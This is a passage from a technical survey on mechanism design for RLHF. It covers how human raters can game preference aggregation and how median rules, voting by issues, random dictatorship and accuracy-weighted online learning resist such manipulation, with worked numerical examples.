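The bound assumes that raters may rank at least four answers in any order, that their rewards are comparable, and that the provider judges the result by the average reward. It also assumes no payments and no KL penalty. The bound covers only methods that make honesty exactly optimal for each rater, whatever the others report, so a method that leaves a small gain from lying can do better. Kleine Buening and colleagues state the $k$-fold loss as a worst case. When raters largely agree, following only one of them loses little average reward.

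Language models sample their answers, so randomized methods matter most in practice. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to these methods with a second example, in which every rater has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. Choosing a random rater's favourite gives a total reward of about 1, while the shared second choice would give nearly $k$. Sometimes choosing the drawn rater's second choice could find the shared answer, but this would fail if that answer were further down everyone's ranking.

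This part of the proof has a gap, however. A rater's choice between two single answers depends only on which one they rank higher, but a choice between two lotteries also depends on how strongly they like each answer. The theorem for lotteries requires honest reporting to be the rater's best option for all preference strengths consistent with their ranking. The voting rule in the proof guarantees this only for the rewards used in the construction, so a randomised method that responds to preference strength might beat the bound. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* notes that describing every strategyproof rule for such preferences is a long-standing open problem.

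### Why a median resists exaggeration

A provider can avoid dictatorship if raters' preferences have more structure. Suppose three raters put weights of −1, 0.2 and 0.9 on a feature such as technical detail. The median is 0.2 and the mean is 0.03. If the third rater reports 3 instead of 0.9, the mean rises to 0.73, but the median doesn't move. The third rater can change the median only by reporting less than 0.2, which would move it further from 0.9. Likewise, the first rater can only move it further from −1.

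Taking the median also stops the attack described earlier, in which one of eleven raters ruins the result by claiming to care only about tables. The other ten give tables no weight, so the median weight on tables is zero.

But a rater with a weight of 0.9 on detail wants answers with as much detail as possible, not a median of 0.9, so whether they report honestly depends on how the provider turns the medians into a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average features a model can produce form a hyperrectangle, or box, so a model can have any amount of one feature within its range, whatever its amounts of the others.

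The best model for a given set of weights then maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of each median matters, so with an odd number of raters and perfect information, the rule amounts to a majority vote on each feature. A rater who wants more of a feature can do no better than vote for more. The $1/k$ bound no longer applies because the box lets features vary independently, whereas in the voting construction, making one answer more likely makes the others less likely.

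### When features compete

Without the box, the size of each median matters as well as its sign, and exaggeration can pay again. Suppose a hospital chatbot's answer has room for either cardiology detail or a plain explanation, but not both, and the provider picks whichever has the higher median weight:

| | Weight on detail | Weight on plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.4 |
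| Rater 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rater 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Median with honest reports | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Rater 1, misreporting | 1 | −1 |
| Median with the misreport | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With honest reports, the chatbot gives the plain explanation, which is worth 0.4 to rater 1. With the misreport, it gives the detailed answer, which is worth 0.5 to rater 1 but reduces the total for all three raters from 1.7 to 1.6. If an answer had room for both, the chatbot would include both with or without the misreport, because all the medians are positive.

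The assumption is hard to satisfy for language models, since a short answer can't also be exhaustive. With 20 features, the box has about a million corners, and the provider must be able to produce a model at each one. The assumption is more plausible when different features matter on different prompts, such as tone in condolence letters and level of detail in code reviews.

### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

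In practice, the provider sees only comparisons and has to estimate each rater's weights from them. The algorithm that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose for this is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It has four steps:

1. For each rater $i$, find the weights $\hat\theta_i$ that make that rater's $n$ comparisons most probable.
2. Draw a confidence set $C_i$ around $\hat\theta_i$, which contains the weights behind the rater's reports with high probability. The set is narrow for features that the rater's comparisons tested often and wide for those they rarely tested.
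3. Pick one set of weights from each $C_i$ and take the median separately for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy, meaning each way the model could answer prompts, by its lowest reward under any of these medians. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose the estimates for the three raters are again −1, 0.2 and 0.9, each with a margin of error of 0.3, and the feature can range from −1 to 1. The median is the middle rater's weight, which could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5. Any nonzero amount of the feature might therefore do harm, so the algorithm sets the feature to zero. With nine times as many comparisons, the margin falls to 0.1, the median lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the algorithm sets the feature to 1.

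This caution also makes the method only approximately strategyproof. With the wider margin, the middle rater gets nothing by answering honestly. If that rater answers as someone with a weight of 0.6 would, the possible medians run from 0.3 to 0.9 and the algorithm sets the feature to 1, which is worth 0.2 to the rater. With the narrower margin, the honest report already produces this outcome, so the rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

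Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that raters who follow a dominant strategy would exaggerate the size of their weights but never reverse the sign, and that exaggerating this way can't reduce welfare. In the example, exaggeration raises the total reward from 0 to 0.1. But if the third rater's weight were 0.4 instead of 0.9, the same exaggeration would lower the total to −0.4, because the majority's mild preference would override one rater's strong objection.

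### What the algorithm guarantees

Let $d$ be the number of features and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the estimates fall outside their confidence sets. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the most that rater $i$ can gain by lying is

$$\text{gain}_i\le c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\kappa_i$ measures how well the rater's comparisons cover the possible policies. Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons per rater. The constant also hides a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, because a rater who nearly always prefers the same answer reveals little about how strongly. Raising the largest reward from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy by about 870.

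If raters report honestly, the average reward falls short of the highest possible by at most

$$\text{loss}\le c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+c\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy, for the rater whose data cover it worst. The first term allows for the difference between the median and the mean, and shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second allows for errors in the estimated weights, and shrinks with more comparisons per rater. But it also contains a factor of $k$, so extra raters help only if each one answers many more questions. Ignoring the logarithms, halving both terms takes four times as many raters and 64 times as many comparisons from each. The bound may overstate what is needed, since the factor of $k$ remains even when all raters have identical preferences.

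The first term has a more serious problem. The proof treats the median of many raters' weights as approaching their mean, which is true if preferences are symmetric around the mean but not in general. Suppose 60% of raters mildly like a feature, with a weight of 0.2, and 40% strongly dislike it, with a weight of −1. The mean is −0.28, so the best policy sets the feature to −1, for an average reward of 0.28. But the algorithm uses the median, which is 0.2, so it sets the feature to 1 and gets an average reward of −0.28. Recruiting more raters from the same population doesn't close this gap. The method doesn't account for how strongly people feel, which makes it hard to manipulate but lets a majority with mild preferences outvote a minority with much stronger ones.

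### Why the data must cover every policy

To find a good policy, a provider mainly needs data about the answers that the best policy would give. Strategyproofness requires more, because honesty must be best whatever the other raters report, and their reports could lead to almost any policy. A rater whose comparisons say little about some feature then has a reason to exaggerate their view of it, as the middle rater did above. The coefficient in the first guarantee therefore takes the worst case over all policies:

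$$\kappa_i=\max_\pi\sqrt{z_\pi^{\top}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,z_\pi}$$

Here $z_\pi$ lists the average features of policy $\pi$, and the matrix $\Sigma_i$ records how much the answers in rater $i$'s comparisons differed on each feature.

Suppose the two features are friendliness and safety warnings, each ranging from 0 to 1. In 99% of a rater's comparisons, the answers differ by one unit in friendliness alone, and in the other 1% by one unit in warnings alone. If the best policy is friendly and has no warnings, its coefficient $\kappa_i$ is about 1, so the data cover it well. If the best policy has both features at their maximum, $\kappa_i$ is about 10, and splitting the comparisons evenly would reduce it to 2. The provider would therefore need about 25 times as many comparisons with the uneven data as with an even split to get the same guarantee.

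The provider chooses the comparisons, so raters can't affect their own coverage. The comparisons should cover features that the provider expects the final model to ignore, though this may seem wasteful if the only aim is a good model. Less coverage is needed if honesty only has to be a rater's best choice when the others are honest too. The data then need to cover only the policy that honest reports would produce.

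### A weaker bound for anonymous comparisons

Pessimistic Median of MLEs needs a record of which rater made each comparison. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a method that works with anonymous, pooled comparisons. They call its aim population-proportional alignment, which means the model should give each answer with a probability that roughly matches the share of people who like it best.

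Pooled comparisons don't fully reveal these shares, but they do limit them. If only 45% of people prefer answer B to answer A, at most 45% can have B as their favourite. For each answer $i$, let $u_i$ be its lowest percentage against any other answer. The method gives each answer a probability of

$$\pi(i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

Kim and colleagues use the following population to show how a group can manipulate standard RLHF, which picks the winner of a Borda count. In this population, 30% rank the answers A, B, C, another 45% rank them B, A, C, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. The 45% can misreport by moving A from second place to last:

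| Method | Probability of B with honest reports | Probability of B after the misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF without a KL penalty | 0% | 100% |
| Population-proportional alignment | 36% | 45% |

The misreport still pays under the proportional method, but it only brings B up to the group's true share. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with share $w$ can never raise the probability of its favourite answer above

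$$\frac{u}{u+1-w}\le\frac{1+w}{2}$$

where $u$ is the value of $u_i$ for that answer. The first limit is 45% in this example, which the misreport reaches exactly, while the simpler one on the right is 72.5%. Neither limit shrinks as the provider collects more comparisons, unlike the gain from lying under Pessimistic Median of MLEs.

The proof also assumes that a group cares only about how often its favourite appears. In the example, the misreport lowers the probability of A, the group's second choice, from 44% to 30% and raises that of C, its last choice, from 20% to 25%. If the group values B at 1 and C at 0, it gains from misreporting only if it values A at less than about 0.64.

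### Tests on data and models

Kim and colleagues measured how much groups could gain from misreporting their preferences, using 1,297 people's rankings of the same 20 films. On average, one group's misreporting raised the probability of its favourite film by 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF. The increase was 1.2 points under Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. It was less than 0.1 points under a version of the proportional method that gives popular answers some extra weight. Proportionality also reduced majority approval considerably. The basic version, without the extra weight, recommended films that people preferred to a randomly chosen one 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF.

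They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, but measured only how often people or groups would prefer its answers and how proportional those answers were. In one test, 1,000 simulated people compared colours. The basic proportional method beat the original model 62% of the time, compared with 86% for direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The least represented group's favourite colour still appeared only 9% as often as exact proportionality would require. In a second test, where groups preferred different styles of answer, the corresponding figure was 50%, against 38% for the standard method, and the two methods' win rates differed by less than one percentage point. GPT-4.1, an older model, supplied the comparisons and classified the answers in this second test, so the figures depend on its judgement.

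Kleine Buening and colleagues prove results for Pessimistic Median of MLEs, including an extension to multi-step tasks, but do not test it on a language model. The method's first step, estimating each person's preferences separately, is feasible with real data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* fitted separate weights on 15 features for each of 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers. The later steps are harder to apply to language models, because fine-tuning can change the features and no developer can produce every combination of them. A useful experiment would pay raters according to how well the finished model suits them, let them answer as they like, and compare the median with ordinary averaging.

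## Deciding by votes on each query or by a randomly chosen participant

The median method needs a model that can have any amount of one feature, regardless of how much it has of the others. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz and colleagues (2026) drop this requirement by counting which answer each participant prefers on each query, rather than how much they value each feature. They still assume that a participant's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and treat every query as a choice between two answers.

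### One vector for a model's effect on everyone

For a query $z$, let $\alpha_z$ list how much more of each feature the first answer has than the second. A participant with weights $\theta_i$ gains $\alpha_z\cdot\theta_i$ when the model gives the first answer instead of the second. If the model does so with probability $p_z$, the participant's welfare, compared with a model that flips a coin, is

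$$U_i=\mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z-\tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\cdot\theta_i\big]=\theta_i\cdot\psi,\qquad \psi=\mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z-\tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big]$$

The average is over the queries that users send. The vector $\psi$ is the model's impact. It doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so this one vector is enough to calculate every participant's welfare.

For example, three hospitals share a chatbot that gets half its queries from doctors and half from parents. Each query has a detailed answer and a plain one. For doctors, the detailed answer has 2 more units of detail than the plain one. For parents, it has the same 2 extra units of detail but 2 fewer units of reassurance.

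| | Weight on detail | Weight on reassurance | Gain from detailed answer to doctors | Gain from detailed answer to parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart centre | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Rehabilitation clinic | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Children's hospital | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −2 |

A model that always gives the detailed answer has impact (1, −½), so the heart centre's welfare is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × ½ = 0.75. The other three models that always answer a given query the same way have impacts (0, ½), (0, −½) and (−1, ½). The impacts of models that vary their answers fill the parallelogram with these four corners. Parents can't get more detail without less reassurance, so the parallelogram isn't a box and the median method's guarantee doesn't apply.

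With any finite number of queries, the possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call the impact space. Total welfare is linear in the impact, so some corner always maximises it. Here the best corner is (0, ½), where doctors get detailed answers, parents get plain ones, and total welfare is 1.

### Why counting sides makes honesty optimal

A voting-by-issues rule, such as majority voting, computes a probability $p_z$ only from which side each participant takes on each query. An extra vote for an answer must never make that answer less likely, and a unanimous vote must determine the answer.

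A participant's welfare is a sum with one term per query, and their vote on a query affects only that query's term. Voting for the preferred answer maximizes that term, given the other votes. An honest report does this on every query, so no misreport can do better. Exaggerating achieves nothing because the rule doesn't use the size of a preference.

In the earlier example, where cardiology detail and a plain explanation compete for space, rater 1 manipulated the median rule by exaggerating. A majority vote on that query gives rater 1 the detailed answer by two votes to one, without any exaggeration. The total reward is still 1.6 instead of the possible 1.7.

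Random dictatorship is the special case where $p_z$ is the share of votes for the first answer, with each vote weighted by that participant's fixed odds of being drawn. With equal odds, the three hospitals' chatbot gives the detailed answer to two thirds of doctors and one third of parents. Total welfare is ⅓, compared with 1 under majority voting. Expected welfare is the same whether the provider draws one hospital for the whole deployment or a new one for each query. Honesty is optimal even for a hospital that doesn't know the odds, as long as they don't depend on its report.

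Gibbard's theorem excludes almost every rule except random dictatorship because it allows participants to have any preferences over the outcomes. Linear preferences are a narrower class, so other rules can also meet the theorem's conditions.

A participant drawn to decide may not care which answer wins, even if others do. Random serial dictatorship therefore draws an order of participants, and each in turn narrows the remaining answers to their favourites. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) describes this rule as strategyproof, but proves that when participants may be indifferent, no extension of random dictatorship is both strategyproof and fully efficient. A rule is fully efficient if no other lottery would be better for some participant and worse for none.

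### Strategyproof rules as menus

A rule is strategyproof if and only if it is equivalent to offering each participant a menu of models that depends only on the others' reports, and giving the participant their favourite. Under such a rule, a participant who lies can only get another model from the same menu, which they like no better. Conversely, for any strategyproof rule, the menu is the set of models the participant could get by varying their report, and they must get their favourite of these by reporting honestly, because otherwise they could gain by lying.

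The other two hospitals disagree about doctors and both want plain answers for parents, so under majority voting the heart centre's menu has two models, which differ only in what doctors get. An honest report gets the heart centre the one it prefers. If the provider instead maximised total reported reward, the heart centre could get any of the four corners by changing its report. An honest report would get it only its second-best corner, worth 0.25, while reporting weights of (3, 0) would get it the best, worth 0.75.

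### Turning the lottery into a single model

A provider doesn't need a separate model for each participant, because Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any impact inside the space can come from a single model. For the three hospitals, a model with weights of about 0.35 on detail and 0.69 on reassurance gives detailed answers exactly as often as the lottery does.

With more queries than features, the model usually can't match the lottery on each query, but it can match the lottery's overall effect on welfare. Suppose detail is the only feature, two thirds of participants want more of it, and the answers differ by 1 unit on one query and by 3 on another, equally common one. The lottery gives the detailed answer 67% of the time on both. The model gives it 57% of the time on the first and 70% on the second. Everyone's overall welfare is the same as under the lottery, because the second query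 counts three times as much as the first. The match holds only for this mix of queries, so if users later send mostly the first kind, the majority gets less detail than the lottery would give.

If participants agree unanimously on some queries, the target may lie on the edge of the impact space. A single model can then get arbitrarily close to the target, but only with ever larger weights.

### When ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof

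Ordinary training on pooled labels can produce the same single model. Training adjusts the model until small changes no longer improve its fit to the labels. If $\mu_z$ is the share of labels that favour the first answer to query $z$, this means

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(\mu_z-p_z)\,\alpha_z\big]=0$$

The trained model therefore has the same impact as a procedure that answers each query by copying a randomly drawn rater's choice, as long as the training comparisons cover queries in the same proportions as users ask them. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, $\mu_z$ is a share of votes and the rule is voting by issues. If each rater also supplies the same share of labels on every query, the rule is random dictatorship.

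Raters whose choices vary have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Someone who would honestly choose an answer 60% of the time contributes 0.6 of a vote to it, but could contribute a whole vote by always choosing it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating more always helps a rater more. If every rater exaggerates as much as possible, the result is again random dictatorship. A provider could therefore tell raters to always mark the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, since doing so also serves them best.

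Raters can't follow this instruction perfectly. In a dataset on kidney allocation, people changed their answer on 6.9% of repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues find that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets is systematic, so collecting more labels would not average it out.

Even with perfect labels, the single model can make mistakes on individual queries. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a linear reward fitted to pooled comparisons can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers, a mistake that copying a random rater would never make. The same few weights must fit all the comparisons, so the fit may get a unanimous one wrong.

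### Why other proofs find that RLHF can be gamed

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that raters can game RLHF methods, and so do Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, even for raters who never waver. These results are compatible with the one above because they differ in what the labels reveal and in what the provider does with them:

| | Model chooses between two answers at the odds in the labels | Model gives the answer with the highest score |
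|---|---|---|
| Labels show only sides | Honesty is optimal | Misreporting can pay |
| Labels also show strengths | Exaggerating pays | Exaggerating can pay |

Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples belong in the bottom right cell, because their learner recovers the strength of each rater's preferences and maximises either total reward or the reward of the worst-off rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues study the top right cell, where the model gives the answer that wins the Borda count.

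Kim and colleagues' example shows why the last step matters. In its population, 30% rank three answers A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, A gets 43% of the points, B 40% and C 17%. When the 45% group dishonestly puts A last, A falls to 28% and C rises to 32%, while B stays at 40%. A model that always gives the top-scoring answer switches from A to B, which is why the lie helped the group under standard RLHF. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its points still gives B 40% of the time, so the lie only replaces some A answers, the group's second choice, with C, its last choice. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) lists such lotteries over points among the strategyproof rules.

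Real training usually falls between the two columns. If 60% of labels favour one of two answers and the reference model gives each answer half the time, training with $\beta=1$ produces the favoured answer 60% of the time, but $\beta=0.1$ produces it 98% of the time. The proof that RLHF is strategyproof covers only models that give answers at the same odds as the labels, so it provides little evidence about a provider that optimises hard against a learned reward.

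### The cost of ignoring strength

Suppose nine people prefer the first of two answers by 0.1 each, and one person prefers the second by 2. The second answer is better in total, by 2 to 0.9. Always giving the second answer adds 0.55 to total welfare compared with a coin flip. Majority voting always gives the first answer and loses 0.55 compared with the coin flip. Random dictatorship, which lets a randomly chosen person decide, gives the first answer 90% of the time and loses 0.44.

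Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a realistic version, in which a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the richer students slightly but badly hurts students who need the grant to afford college.

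The provider can't fix this with a better analysis of the same comparisons, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by total welfare from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues note that the time a rater takes to answer may reveal how much they care. But a rater who knew that the provider used response times could answer faster or slower on purpose, which would bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

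Random dictatorship can also miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. Suppose two people disagree on two equally common queries:

| | Gain from first answer, query 1 | Gain from first answer, query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Person 2 | −0.9 | −1.1 |

If the model gives the first answer to query 1 and the second answer to query 2, each person gets their preferred answer on the query they care slightly more about, and each gains 0.05 compared with a coin flip. Random dictatorship never produces this compromise, and its total welfare is zero whatever each person's chance of being chosen.

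Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any fixed odds of choosing each participant, random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare under some preferences, unless only one person's welfare counts. They also prove that the loss is small when everyone's weights are close to the average.

### Tests on four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the size of the loss in practice by fitting weights to people's choices in four existing datasets and calculating each rule's effect on everyone. The table shows the share of the best possible welfare that is lost under random dictatorship with equal odds. The majority's lead is the average gap between the larger and smaller shares of votes on a query. The last column shows how well the fitted weights predict choices that were not used in the fitting.

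| Choices about | Majority's lead | Welfare lost | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language-model answers | 60 points | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss shrinks as agreement on queries grows. Agreement about features predicts the loss less well. People mostly agreed on which features of a food recipient count in its favour, but they still split on many queries because choosing between the options meant trading one feature against another. The trolley figure is the least reliable, since the fitted weights predict those choices only slightly better than chance.

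The three main rules are maximising total welfare, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship. Each leaves some of the 2,387 annotators of language-model answers worse off than random answers would. Across the four datasets, random dictatorship spreads welfare most evenly when people choose decisively.

Letting a feature's value level off or accelerate clearly improved predictions only in the kidney dataset. For language-model answers, it raised the share of choices predicted correctly to 77.3%, but the predicted probabilities fitted the choices worse. A provider that wrongly assumed linear preferences would lose about 1% of welfare in the kidney dataset and at most 4% in the others. These tests measure welfare under honest reports, because nobody in the datasets had a model to influence.

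### Guaranteeing a minimum for everyone

A provider can rule out serious harm by maximising total welfare while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this harm-bounded alignment. It is equivalent to maximising a weighted total that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. With a floor of zero, nobody does worse than they would with random answers. Setting the highest floor that any model can meet protects the worst-off person as much as possible.

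Among the 2,387 annotators, floors removed the worst outcomes but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. A few annotators caused most of this drop. Removing one of them would let the model move back toward the highest total welfare and benefit everyone else.

Floors also bring back the incentive to exaggerate. With nine people on one side and one on the other, as above, a floor of −0.02 requires the model to give the nine their answer at least 30% of the time, which lowers total welfare from 0.55 to 0.22. If one of the nine claims to prefer that answer by 1 instead of 0.1, the model must give it 48% of the time to keep that person's apparent loss within the floor. The exaggeration reduces that person's true loss from 0.02 to 0.002 and lowers total welfare to 0.022.

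Wojtowicz and colleagues also test a floor that lets each person lose at most 5% of their own best possible welfare. Exaggerating the strength of one's preferences doesn't tighten this floor, because it raises the permitted loss in proportion. But the provider still picks the outcome with the highest total reported strength, so exaggerating can benefit the person who does it.

### Who sets the weights

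In a random dictatorship, each participant's odds of being chosen determine how often their preferences prevail, and honest reporting is optimal whether or not the odds are fair. In pooled RLHF, whoever recruits the raters and assigns their comparisons sets these odds, often without meaning to. If cardiologists supply 60% of the labels on doctors' queries and 10% on parents' queries, those are their shares of the vote. The provider must also fix how much each rater labels, because otherwise raters can gain influence by labelling more, even if every label is honest.

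Pretraining weights people unequally before any rater sees the model. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) compares a language model trained only to predict text to a random dictatorship in which each writer's odds of being chosen depend on how much text they produced. If the provider uses such a model as the reference model, the KL penalty keeps part of that weighting in the fine-tuned model. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should choose the odds and the floors.

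## Raters who steer a model that keeps learning

Voting rules and random dictatorship fix each rater's influence in advance. A provider that collects feedback every week can instead give more influence to raters whose past reports proved accurate. But repeated rounds also give raters new strategies. A rater can misreport this week to gain influence over later rounds, or build trust by reporting honestly for months and then lie when the stakes are high.

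### Weighting raters by their accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a rule that needs no payments. In each round, every rater sees the same pairs of answers. For each pair, rater $i$ reports a probability $q_i$ that the first answer is the better one, and the provider takes the weighted average

$$\bar q=\frac{\sum_i w_iq_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

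The provider trains the model on these averages and releases it. Customers' experience then shows which answer was really better, recorded as $o=1$ for the first and $o=0$ for the second. Every rater starts with a weight of 1, and after each round the provider multiplies it by

$$1-\alpha\times\text{the average of }(q_i-o)^2\text{ over the round's pairs}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how harshly errors count. The table works through two rounds with one pair each and $\alpha=0.4$. The first answer turns out better in round 1 and the second in round 2.

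| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Report | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.64 | |
| Weight in round 2 | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.744 | |
| Report | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Squared error | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.81 | |
| Weight in round 3 | 0.960 | 0.876 | 0.503 | |
| Share of total weight | 41% | 37% | 22% | |

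Honesty is optimal because a rater's weight depends on the squared error of their report. If a rater believes that the first answer is better with probability $b$, the expected squared error of a report $q$ is $(q-b)^2+b(1-b)$. The rater can't change the second term, and only an honest report, $q=b$, makes the first term zero. In round 1, rater B expects a weight of 0.904 after honestly reporting 0.6, but only 0.84 after reporting 1. Since weights multiply from round to round, a lower weight now also lowers the weight in every later round.

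### Comparison with the average and the median

Hao and Duan compare the provider's total squared error with that of the most accurate single rater. Online learning calls the difference regret, but it measures the provider's loss, not a rater's gain from lying. With $N$ raters, $T$ rounds and $\alpha=\tfrac23\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, this learning regret is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

so the average per round shrinks towards zero as rounds accumulate. Plain averaging and the median carry no such guarantee. Suppose one of five raters is always right and the other four always report 50%:

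| Rule | Squared error in round 1 | Squared error in round 100 | Total over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.16 | 0.16 | 16 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Accuracy weights | 0.16 | 0.007 | 6.6 |

The bound is much weaker than this result. For five raters and 100 rounds, it allows a regret of 26.9, yet a provider that ignored its raters and always recorded 50% would have a total error of only 25. The bound falls below that strategy's error after about 116 rounds with five raters and 332 rounds with 100 raters, which would take more than six years at one round a week.

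Hao and Duan ran simulations using summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 pairs per round. With 100 raters, average regret fell towards zero under their rule and stayed above zero under the other two. With five raters and 100 rounds, the raters' weights ended up in order of their accuracy. Hao and Duan generated the raters' opinions and the correct answers at random, so the simulations test how well the rule learns, not whether people report honestly.

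Hao and Duan also argue that the median is not truthful. This seems to contradict the earlier result that a median resists exaggeration, but the two results assume that raters want different things. Hao and Duan assume that raters care only about their weight and that only the rater who supplies the median gets any, so everyone tries to guess what the others will report. A rater who wants the result to be close to their own opinion has no reason to guess.

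### Raters who want a larger share or think ahead

The proof assumes that raters maximise their weight, but a rater's influence depends on their share of the total weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that the same update rule stops being truthful when raters care about their share.

In their example, one rater believes the first answer has a 0.5 chance of being better, while all the others report 0. If the first answer wins, the others lose a lot of weight, so each unit of the first rater's weight becomes a larger share of the total. The first rater therefore benefits from having more weight in that case, and can get it by reporting slightly more than 0.5. With three raters and $\alpha=0.4$, the best report is about 0.53, but it adds only 0.01 percentage points to the rater's expected share. With very many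 raters, the best report approaches 0.625 and gives a relative increase in the share of about 0.7%. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the incentive further.

Freeman and colleagues remove this incentive by updating the shares directly. If $s_i$ is rater $i$'s share and $\ell_i$ their error, the new share is

$$s_i\Big(1-\alpha\big(\ell_i-\sum_j s_j\ell_j\big)\Big)$$

A rater gains by being more accurate than the weighted average. The shares always add up to 1, so they don't need a further division that would distort the incentive. After round 1 in the table above, both rules give shares of about 37%, 35% and 28%. On forecasts for 267 American football games, the repaired rule was about as accurate as the original when both received the same reports.

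The repaired rule guarantees honesty only for raters who care about nothing beyond the next round. Raters who look further ahead can sometimes gain by lying, though the gains were negligible in the examples Freeman and colleagues found. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first rule that keeps these raters exactly truthful while average regret still shrinks to zero. Before each round, the provider goes back over all past rounds. For each one, it picks a rater at random and gives them a penalty point with a probability that rises with their error in that round. The rater with the fewest points supplies the next report. A penalty point never helps a rater in any future round, so honest reporting is always best.

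The proof assumes raters believe that outcomes and other raters' reports are independent across rounds. Learning is also slower, because regret grows roughly with $\sqrt{TN}$ instead of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. With 100 raters, regret is nearly five times as large, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

All these guarantees assume that raters want influence for its own sake. A hospital wants influence in order to change the model, so at some point it will be willing to give some up to do that. Suppose that in round 3 of the worked example, rater A believes the first answer has a 0.7 probability of being better, and the other two raters report 0.4. If rater A reports honestly, the average is 0.52. If it reports 1, the average is 0.65, much closer to its real opinion, and it loses an expected 3.6% of its weight. If the round contained 50 pairs and rater A lied about only one, the expected loss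 would be 0.07%. Lying in the last round has no penalty, because there are no later rounds in which rater A could use the weight it loses.

### Checking reports against sensors

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, a 2026 extension of Hao and Duan's work, applies the same update rule to questions whose answers can be measured. Drivers might judge which of two explanations correctly describes the traffic on a route. Days later, the platform checks their reports against data from sensors in the road. California has nearly 40,000 of these sensors.

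The sensors may be wrong. If a check fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, a rater's best report differs from their true belief by at most $\epsilon$, and the provider's average error per round grows by at most $2\epsilon$. For example, with a 10% failure rate, a driver who is certain a road is clear does best to report a 10% chance of congestion.

A second addition covers raters who arrive late. A newcomer with weight $w_{\text{new}}$ whose expected error is lower than an established rater's by at least $\Delta$ overtakes that rater, in expected weight, within about

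$$\frac{\ln(w_{\text{old}}/w_{\text{new}})}{\alpha\Delta}$$

rounds. This can still take long. With five raters, 500 planned rounds, an error gap of 0.1 and a tenth of the established rater's weight, the limit is 431 rounds.

The result assumes that newcomers start with less weight than established raters, which the provider has to ensure. Under the rule, weights only fall. With $\alpha=0.12$, an honest rater with an average squared error of 0.2 has a weight of about 0.09 after 100 rounds. If newcomers started at 1, each would have about 11 times the weight of that honest rater, and any rater could recover lost influence by registering under a new name.

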